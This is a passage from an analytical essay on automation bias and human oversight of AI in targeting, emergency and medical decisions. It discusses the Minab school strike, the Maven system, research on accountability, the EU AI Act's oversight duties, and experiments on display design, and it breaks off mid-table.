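The army disputed this account in 2024. It said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* reports that the army also argues its AI systems enhance precision. The rule and the 20-second check could both be real, because officers under pressure can turn a required examination into a formality. But the accounts of six officers are not enough to establish how common that was across an army.

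### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab were sending children home because the US-Israeli war on Iran had begun that day. Many parents had not yet arrived when at least two missiles hit the school and a pharmacy next door. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, including 123 children. Weapons experts identified the remains of an American Tomahawk cruise missile.

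The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). A wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) found satellite images showing three new public entrances, walls painted blue and pink, and a sports field marked on the asphalt. The school also had a website with photographs of its pupils.

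The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target when it sent its data to Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war. An analyst had flagged the change in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. People reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

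### Competing accounts of the error

The first accounts blamed people. On 11 March, The New York Times reported preliminary findings that CENTCOM officers had used the outdated data to set the coordinates for the strike. Investigators had considered whether AI was responsible, but officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old data against newer images, but they sometimes don't in the opening days of a war.

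Similar mistakes happened before militaries used AI for targeting. In 1999 the CIA relied on outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens.

In July, CNN's sources said senior officers had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list "needed to be re-vetted", according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). Two of the three sources said commanders had ignored these warnings out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the lists significantly. The alerts were part of the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

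In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and proposes targets and ways to attack them. People involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the school, among other sites, for attack, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They said some CENTCOM staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that Maven had ordered or carried out the attack.

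Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to The Public's Radio's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*. A specialist might have missed the error, but would have been responsible for looking for it.

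Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the statement could be narrowly true. If Maven received a false record and processed it as designed, the software did not malfunction. A critic could reply that a system is poorly designed if it recommends a target without checking how old the information is.

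The Pentagon's findings might settle some of this. Investigators submitted them to CENTCOM in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official said the later delay arose because they had to examine failures that went back years. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. They were still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

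The accounts are mostly compatible. People made the original mistake, since the database entry was wrong long before Maven used it. Maven could then have turned that mistake into a recommendation that staff trusted too much. If CNN's and Bloomberg's sources are all right, staff followed a wrong recommendation (a commission error), while commanders rejected a correct warning (under-reliance). Both choices avoided delaying the targeting process. Over-reliance on AI therefore explains only part of this, since commanders seem to have disregarded computer output when it would have slowed them down.

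But all of these sources are anonymous, and people involved in an investigation may prefer to blame software or another agency. Nobody has published what Maven displayed about the school, or whether the person who approved the strike could see how old the record was.

### How long each target got

Officers and officials who favour Maven think it helps people judge. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, as saying that AI tools sift through data in seconds so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said Maven gives commanders one display in place of eight or nine separate systems. An officer who doesn't have to switch between systems has more time to think about what they show.

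But the pace of the attack also rose. According to Keating, US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. One team reviewing all of them around the clock would have had about 86 seconds for each, while twenty teams working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes for each.

The number of teams is unknown, and staff had prepared many of the targets earlier. The Decoder reports that CENTCOM reviewed targets before the war. If 20 teams had worked ten hours a day for the four weeks before the war, with one team on each target, they would have had 5.6 hours per target. The rate of attack on the first day therefore doesn't show how long anyone spent considering each target.

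The following weeks may be better evidence, because fewer targets could have come from lists prepared in peacetime. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Twenty teams working around the clock would have had about 84 minutes for each target. Klare writes that Maven, combined with Anthropic's language model Claude, can review damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes. If people checked those lists just as quickly, the 84-minute average would greatly overstate the time they spent on each target.

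Lack of time alone does not seem to explain why reviewers failed to identify the school. It had been separate from the base for about ten years, and the analyst had flagged the change seven years before the strike. If comparing a target with a recent satellite image takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or about one day's work for 20 people. A proper review would take longer, but even a brief one might have found the sports field.

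The military also had an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. It remains unclear whether anyone started vetting the school.

Finding people to do such checks was already difficult. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, the programme that grew into the current system, told the newspaper that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely fill the jobs. Software that produces target lists faster does not replace people who know when a list is out of date, and it may hide the shortage because commanders still receive complete lists on time.

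The critics are right that a faster system can leave checking undone, but they have not shown that Maven reduced the time people spent on each target, which would require comparing review times before and after its introduction. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Minab supports that concern whichever account is correct, because people could approve the target without discovering that it was a school.

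### Changes to target review

After the strike, Palantir upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation, according to Keating. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that CENTCOM tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The Decoder describes a further proposal for automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps, with anomalies flagged for a person to examine.

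Such a comparison might well have flagged the school, which also appeared in a local business listing. If it flagged 5 percent of 1,000 targets, 20 teams could spend two hours on each of the 50 flagged sites and finish in five hours. Automation would then give people more time for the targets that most needed judgement, as its supporters hope. But the comparison would miss a school with no public listing, and reviewers might examine the 950 unflagged targets less carefully.

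The warnings CNN described are a bigger problem for this plan. If the targeting software already showed officers warnings to check old intelligence and commanders ignored them, they could ignore another warning too. A rule that kept a flagged target off the strike list until someone had resolved the doubt would be harder to ignore, but it would also cause the delay commanders reportedly wanted to avoid.

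### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report circulated across the US military that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026).

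Officials discovered the error and called off the operation. According to Keating, military planes were already in the air. CNN's account does not explain how officials found the error, so a routine check, a suspicious officer or luck could have exposed it. The account also does not explain exactly how the analyst used the chatbot.

Keating considers the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but it depends on what other evidence the analyst had and whether they looked at it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of its sources. An officer who receives a well-written report may then be unable to tell that a chatbot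 supplied its central claim.

People may have had a better chance to check the report about the ship than the targeting of the school in Minab. The ship was a single target, and boarding it could provoke a nuclear power, so senior people had strong reasons to ask questions. A boarding party also takes time to arrive, and commanders can recall it. If the same report had put the ship on a list of 1,000 missile targets, the discovery might have come after the strike. Even so, planes had already taken off in response to the report before people finished checking it.

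### Whether AI targeting reduces civilian harm

The school and the ship are known because something went wrong. If AI prevented a hundred other attacks on civilians, few people would hear about them. A fair test would compare the harm from strikes with and without AI.

Figures from Somalia come closest to this. The US military introduced Project Maven there in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept. At that time, Maven was mainly software for detecting people and vehicles in drone footage. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives Airwars' counts for the two years on either side of Maven's introduction.

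| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes would therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike for the other 19. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance, because the earlier period had so few strikes.

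Looser rules for strikes could also explain both increases. They took effect when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived. The counts also don't show which strikes used AI. The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the timing but suggests that AI caused the rise. Shabibi concludes more carefully that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The figures support this, but Maven could still have prevented some deaths while the looser rules caused more.

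Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in which Maven's contribution is clearer. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, when Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men. The survivor, Barakat, said they were friends driving him home from work at an olive press. He lost an arm, and the US military rejected his claim.

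The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander could not tell from the detection who was inside. He now had one more decision to make in the middle of a raid. If nobody had noticed the vehicle, the men in it would probably have driven past. On another night, the same detection might have saved American soldiers from an ambush. Whether better detection reduces harm therefore depends on how well people can identify what the software finds and whether they have time to do so.

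Researchers also need to know when the military used AI. In February 2024, American airstrikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Weeks later, a senior US official said that AI had helped identify the targets, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). But when journalists asked about the strike that killed him, a military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether it had involved AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

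## Whether accountability restores judgement or only assigns blame

Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. People can't easily answer for how they used AI if the military has no way of knowing whether it helped choose a target. Supporters of accountability hope that people who expect questions will check a machine's output more carefully, and that the right person will answer for a decision that goes wrong. A rule can achieve one of these aims without the other. An officer who signed off 300 targets is easy to identify after a mistake, but signing gave the officer no extra time to examine any of them.

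### What people have to answer for

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how accountability affects people's thinking in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students again flew a simulated aircraft with a monitoring aid that was sometimes wrong. The researchers held some students accountable for their overall performance, and others for the accuracy of their decisions, the speed of their responses, or how well they followed a moving target. A final group was not accountable for anything.

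Students who had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable. Making students answer for their speed or for tracking the target did not bring the same improvement. People seem to concentrate on what they expect to be asked about. Checking a gauge takes time, so a student who must justify slow responses has a reason to skip it. A targeting officer who answers to a commander for the number of targets produced has the same reason to skip checks.

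Making fewer of these errors does not guarantee better results overall, because a suspicious person may also reject correct advice. In the researchers' earlier experiment, the aid was right 88 percent of the time. At that rate, rejecting one more percentage point of the correct advice lowers overall accuracy by 0.88 points, while correcting one more percentage point of the wrong advice raises it by only 0.12. Accountability would improve overall accuracy only if people corrected more than seven extra points of wrong advice for every extra point of correct advice they rejected. Lower overall accuracy could still be acceptable if following one wrong instruction can destroy an aircraft.

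*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which describes parallel experiments with students and pilots, also links feeling accountable to more checking. This may simply be because careful pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check the automation. Airline pilots are also already responsible for their passengers' lives every day, so having to answer a researcher's questions may add little accountability.

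Few newer experiments exist. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students a simulated combat task in which they had to identify friends and enemies. Students made more errors with an aid that was right 60 percent of the time than with one that was right 80 percent of the time, but accountability eliminated this difference. This is encouraging, but each combination of aid and accountability had only about 13 students. The difference could also have disappeared partly because accountable students made worse use of the better aid.

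Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, had 40 people play a simulation with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half thought nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how much they shared with the partner and in the player's and partner's individual scores, but not in the combined score. Accountability may have changed how people worked with the automated partner without making the pair more successful. People who thought nobody was recording their results may have tried less hard than they would in a real job.

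In an experiment with an AI dashboard for choosing among job applicants, people checked more thoroughly when they were told about possible system errors, but not when they were told that they were responsible for the decision. Hiring is very different from handling an emergency, but the result suggests that people need to know what might be wrong as well as have a reason to care.

The best evidence that accountability could help sensemaking comes from older research that did not involve machines, which Wilkins reviews. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that accountable people gave less weight to the first information they received. A machine's score is often the first thing a doctor or officer sees, so accountability could make them less likely to anchor on it. But a later review by Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability helped most when people learned of it before deciding and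 did not know what their audience thought. In a crisis, people usually do know what their audience thinks. For example, a junior officer whose commander wants a target list by noon can prepare for questions by agreeing with the list.

### Getting it right and following the rules

People can be held accountable for the result of a decision or for how they made it. Suppose a dispatcher has instructions to send an ambulance whenever software reports a cardiac arrest, but the caller says the patient is sitting up and talking. A dispatcher accountable for the result might keep the ambulance free for someone else, while one accountable for following procedure can best avoid blame by sending it, even if another patient then has to wait.

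Stanislav Petrov faced a similar conflict, because he was right about the false alarm but had broken the rules. By his own account, his superiors later reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook. But judging him only by the result would also be a problem, because he was far from certain, and the same reasoning would have looked like a disastrous failure of duty if the missiles had been real.

In a ten-month forecasting tournament, researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be held accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning process, both or neither. Accountable forecasters did better than the others, and those who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for process. But answering for process made people share knowledge more effectively, which helped observers make better forecasts.

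The forecasters repeatedly found out whether they had been right. Nurses get similar feedback about sepsis, so a hospital can sensibly hold them to account for both their results and their methods. Officers in a nuclear bunker get no such feedback, so their superiors have little choice but to judge them by their reasoning. Judging them this way is useful only if the approved procedure allows an officer to conclude that the computer is wrong.

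### The moral crumple zone

Even if accountability makes people think harder, the wrong person may be blamed for the outcome. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. According to the definition on EPIC, a site for ethnographers working in industry, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

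Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) describes her clearest example, Air France 447, whose pilots suddenly had to take over from automation that normally did most of the flying. The airline, the manufacturer and the designers had all helped create that situation, but the pilots were the most visible people to blame.

Elish and Tim Hwang had previously studied twentieth-century lawsuits over autopilots. American courts held early on that the crew remained responsible. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), after a collision involving a military aircraft on autopilot, the court held that the people in charge still had to keep a constant lookout. This was reasonable when an autopilot mainly held a course and the crew could look out of the window. It is harder to meet such a demand when people must spot an error in software that has combined thousands of reports.

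The Air France case supports Elish's argument only in part. The pilots made serious errors, and they did not absorb all the blame, because French courts tried both Airbus and Air France for involuntary manslaughter. To show that blame fell unfairly, a critic has to establish how much control each party had, and Elish's metaphor provides no way to measure that.

MIT Technology Review compares the crash with the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors did not charge the company, while the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and relied on the driver to intervene. But investigators found that the driver had been streaming a television programme on a phone, so the driver could be a moral crumple zone for Uber and still deserve some of the blame.

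Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that an interface can act as a "moral buffer" that makes users feel less responsible for harm, especially if they see the computer as a legitimate authority. In the first cockpit experiment, the students who thought the aid had taken over responsibility did make more errors. If Elish and Cummings are both right, software can make an operator feel less responsible before an accident, and the operator can still take most of the blame for the software's mistakes afterward.

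### Human judgement and meaningful control

In its 2024 guidance, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, nevertheless holds doctors responsible for how they use AI and says they should be ready to explain why they did or didn't follow a recommendation. Removing this duty would not automatically make the software company accountable, and might leave patients with nobody to question.

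A similar argument supports keeping commanders responsible. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that some uncertainty will remain however much data a system has. Even if we know a coin is fair, we cannot predict how it will land next, and an enemy's next move can be just as uncertain. Somebody therefore has to judge which risks to accept. The paper advises commanders to ask what a system is meant to do, where its data came from and how often it is updated.

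US policy also relies on human judgement. The 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not set one level for every weapon or require a person to approve each shot. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so it applies awkwardly to planning software such as Maven, which can shape a target list long before anyone chooses a weapon.

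The US *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2022 went further, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. This takes account of how a machine can influence a decision by interpreting the evidence, but it does not specify what the person in the loop should understand.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for such control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their moral responsibility for its effects.

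An officer who approves each target may therefore lack meaningful control. If commanders want to spare schools but their targeting process cannot account for a new playground, the process fails the tracking condition. It fails the tracing condition if the officer doesn't understand how the software uses old records and nobody else takes responsibility for understanding this. But a system could meet both conditions without a person approving every action, if it responds to the right facts and a suitably informed person is responsible for its use.

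This account explains why a human signature is not enough, and it allows responsibility to extend to designers and senior commanders. It is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. Software can meet a commander's wish for speed but not a lawyer's wish for another check. Someone still has to decide which reasons should prevail and how well a person must understand the system.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

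The European Union has tried to turn human oversight into specific duties. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems whose uses the Act lists as high-risk, including software that prioritises emergency calls or triages emergency patients. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), high-risk AI in products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. The Act exempts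 systems used exclusively for military purposes.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had by then published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. A developer who follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. There is still no such standard for human oversight.

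The duty to enable awareness of automation bias may not achieve much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty will be hard to enforce. A provider could warn of the bias in the manual, but a regulator would struggle to prove whether a dispatcher was aware of it during a call. Awareness may not be enough either, since flawed recommendations misled even the physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI.

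Article 14 also allows stronger remedies than awareness. Providers can build oversight measures into a system where technically feasible, specify measures for user organisations to implement, or do both. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate checks could be more useful than the shared monitoring in Skitka's experiment, where pairs of students caught no more errors than individuals. But two reviewers who see the same misleading file may still make the same mistake.

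### The duty to verify a target

In war, the main legal duty comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. What is feasible depends on the time, information and technical means available. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but lawyers treat the duty as customary international law.

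In *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Natali Gbele argues that commanders must assess both the target and the reliability of any AI system that prepared the file on it. Having a person present is not enough if unreliable software controls what that person sees. Gbele also cites the lawyer Marko Milanovic's point that journalists identified the school from public sources, which makes it hard to argue that the military could not have done so.

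But if software makes rapid attacks normal, commanders may start to treat a brief check as all that is feasible. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) warn of this in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* and argue that some friction in the process gives people room to doubt and verify. Their argument is strongest for planned strikes. The Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute to decide because they thought a missile was coming towards them. A commander who attacks a building that has stood for years can usually wait, so a self-imposed deadline is a poor excuse for skipping a check.

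Failing in this duty does not automatically make someone a war criminal. Marta Bo explains in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that the war crime of attacking civilians requires a guilty state of mind. Gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She thinks the failures in the Minab case were so obvious that it would be hard to argue that those responsible did not at least accept the risk.

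That conclusion goes further than the public evidence. An officer who sincerely believed an old record may have been negligent without knowingly risking an attack on a school. It would matter whether the officer saw a reason to doubt the record, and Woodcock and Dorsey emphasise what commanders knew or should have known. If the software did warn that intelligence was old, as reported, those warnings could be important evidence against the people who received and ignored them.

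Responsibility could also fall on whoever set up the software. Bo notes that planners can choose which datasets such platforms use, and that the platforms can flag old data. In her view, failing to configure these functions properly could violate the duty to take precautions. Investigators would need to know the settings and what each person saw, which is one reason she favours better decision logs.

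### When doctors follow or overrule AI

Doctors can face legal risks whether they accept or reject a machine's advice. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen note that American courts generally compare a doctor's treatment with the accepted standard of care. A doctor who harms a patient by following an AI's unusual recommendation could therefore be liable, and is usually safer giving standard treatment, even if the recommendation would have worked better. This gives doctors a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway.

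Potential jurors seem to judge somewhat differently. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a fictional doctor whose patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, the doctor gained no similar benefit from rejecting it and giving standard care. The participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate as a jury would, so the experiment is better evidence of first reactions than of verdicts.

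*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) found that people judged a radiologist more harshly for overruling a correct AI. American adults read about a radiologist who made the same mistake in every version of the case, missing a brain bleed. About 73 percent sided with the patient when an AI had detected the bleed, compared with 56 percent when there was no AI and 50 percent when the AI had missed it too.

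A doctor who expects this reaction has a reason to agree with the machine even when their own examination suggests otherwise. Dispatchers could face the same pressure. A jury hearing about a missed cardiac arrest would learn of the one correct alert that the dispatcher ignored, but in Copenhagen more than four out of five alerts were false.

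## Designs meant to preserve sensemaking, and how they tested

A cardiac arrest alert gives a dispatcher a conclusion to accept or reject. Designers can leave more of the interpretation to the person by having the system show what it has detected without recommending a response, or hold back its advice until the person has formed a view. This takes more of the person's time and attention, which may be scarce in a crisis.

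### Showing the situation without recommending a response

Ice on an aircraft's wings can cause a stall, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose. If the ice is on the tailplane, the pilot has to do almost the opposite and pull back. The pilot therefore has to work out where the ice is before responding, sometimes within seconds.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared two displays for helping pilots respond to icing. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches, most of them with ice. Nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, nine had a command display that showed how to respond, and nine had neither. The displays were right about 70 percent of the time.

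Both displays helped pilots when the information was right, but when it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than pilots without one. Wrong information did the most harm on the command display and in icing conditions the pilots did not know well.

The status display reduced the harm, probably in part because a pilot who reads "tail ice" can check this against how the aircraft is shaking, whereas a pilot who is told to pull back has less reason to ask where the ice is. But the display did not prevent the harm altogether, perhaps because a well-trained pilot goes from reading "tail ice" to pulling back almost at once.

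Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the system is perfectly reliable. That standard may be too strict. Suppose pilots with a command display respond correctly 95 percent of the time when the system is right and 30 percent when it is wrong, while pilots with a status display respond correctly 88 and 60 percent of the time. The status display is then better overall only if the system is right less than about 81 percent of the time. A command also makes sense when there is no time to interpret information, as with a TCAS instruction to climb.

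Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in a simulated military task, in which 18 people decided how to engage enemy targets. Reliable automation made their decisions faster. When the automation was usually right, its occasional errors did more harm if it recommended decisions than if it only organised the information. When it was wrong more often, its errors did harm in both cases.

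Pilots may also do better if they know how far to trust a particular reading. In a later icing experiment, 15 instructor pilots saw the system's confidence as it changed during each approach, and another 15 knew only its overall reliability. The pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls. Showing confidence can help only if the figure is accurate, and a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

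A status display also requires the person to have attention to spare. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier experiments and found that people monitor automation poorly when they are juggling several tasks and manual work competes for their attention. A pilot who is busy with the radio may take "tail ice" as an instruction, so the advantage of a status display could shrink when the cockpit is busiest.

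### Trauma doctors on a countdown

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested both organised information and recommendations with 35 clinicians from six American hospital systems. The icing experiment might suggest that emergency doctors would also do better with organised information than with recommendations.

Each clinician listened to reports on 12 injured children. The reports were based on real cases and lasted about 90 seconds, and the clinicians had until 30 seconds after the end to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, neurosurgery or other urgent treatment. For three children, they had no help. For another three, a display organised the findings as the speaker reported them and marked abnormal readings. For the remaining six, the same display also gave a risk estimate and recommendations on transfusion and neurosurgery when the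 report ended. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of these recommendations wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no help (95 percent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone they were 1.26 times as high, but the interval ran from 0.79 to 1.98, so that display may have made no difference. The difference between the two displays could also be due to chance (P = .15), so the experiment does not show that adding recommendations to information improved decisions. Neither display had a detectable effect on how long people took.

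With the recommendations, clinicians were right 64 to 68 percent of the time, depending on when they settled on an answer, while the recommendations alone were right 75 percent of the time. But the researchers had chosen cases for their difficulty, and they judged answers about neurosurgery by whether the child had received it, which is not quite the same as whether the child needed it.

The recommendations may also explain less of the improvement than the overall result suggests. In about a third of decisions, the clinician had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. Clinicians switched from a wrong answer to a right one 15 times after a correct recommendation, and from a right answer to a wrong one twice after a wrong recommendation. That is a net gain of 13 in 408 decisions, or about three percentage points, while accuracy was roughly ten points higher than with no help.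 Some clinicians gave their first answer only after seeing the recommendation, which could account for part of the gap between those figures.

When clinicians settled on an answer during the report, it was also right more often if a recommendation was due to follow (64 percent) than if they were given only information (55 percent), although the two displays were identical up to that point. Part of this gap is an artefact, because anyone who corrected an early mistake after seeing the recommendation no longer counted as having settled early. Chance could explain some of the rest.

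Eighteen clinicians considered the recommendations and 12 ignored them. One emergency physician thought even wrong advice was useful because "it forces me to stop and think". In a real trauma room, however, advice that arrives after the examination may come too late, since a nurse could already be preparing blood. The system could give advice earlier, but would then have less information to base it on.

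### Commenting on a person's own reasoning

A critiquing system lets people work through a problem themselves and interrupts when it detects a possible mistake. Guerlain and colleagues built one for laboratory staff who identify antibodies in blood to prevent harmful transfusions. In their 1999 evaluation, staff who received critiques made fewer errors than staff who did not.

The critic can catch a mistake while the person is still reasoning, but only if the person records each step on the computer. Laboratory staff already mark up a test sheet, but a fire commander would have to stop and type. What counts as a mistake is also much less clear at a fire than in a laboratory with an established procedure.

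The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed "evaluative AI", which shows the evidence for and against each hypothesis and leaves the choice to the person. This corresponds to comparing frames in the data/frame model. For the premature baby, the screen might list normal monitor readings and normal blood pressure under "the baby is fine", and the undigested food and swollen abdomen under "sepsis". The screen would still omit the limp arm unless the nurse entered it. A person might also judge by counting the items on each side, although one strong sign of sepsis can outweigh five normal readings.

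*Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) described Miller's idea as a proposal that nobody had yet built or tested. Mastrianni and colleagues drew on it when they made mock-ups that separated the evidence for and against a treatment. Six of the nine physicians they interviewed preferred designs that highlighted abnormal readings and changes over time, and the final displays had these features.

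They also cite an experiment on nutrition decisions that offers some indirect support. Participants who saw only the AI's explanations learned more than those who had no AI, but participants who also received a recommendation after making their own decision did not. The participants were online workers rather than experts, but the experiment is relevant to the worry that people who rely on machines get less practice in judging for themselves.

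Another approach is to recommend what information to gather next. Zhang describes a redesigned sepsis tool that suggests laboratory tests to reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis. A doctor who doubts the tool's risk score can then look for evidence that would resolve the doubt, as a person comparing two frames would. However, the tests may take too long for a patient who is getting worse quickly.

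### Helping pilots before the emergency

Airline pilots keep track of places to land during a routine flight, in case they need one. A recommendation that appears only after something goes wrong makes no use of this. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a system could support this preparation.

The researchers built four versions of a tablet tool. The simplest had no AI and showed nearby airports in a table with their weather, runways and distance. The second also recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. The third made no recommendations but marked possible problems at each airport in yellow or red throughout the flight. The fourth combined these hints with recommendations in an emergency. The "AI" was a scoring formula the researchers tuned by hand.

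Thirty-two professional pilots, eight for each version, flew three scenarios in a simulator. In the third, a power failure closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The tool favoured Hanover, which was close and had good connections, but it did not account for the other aircraft that would be heading there. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI used only the information in the table.

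| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
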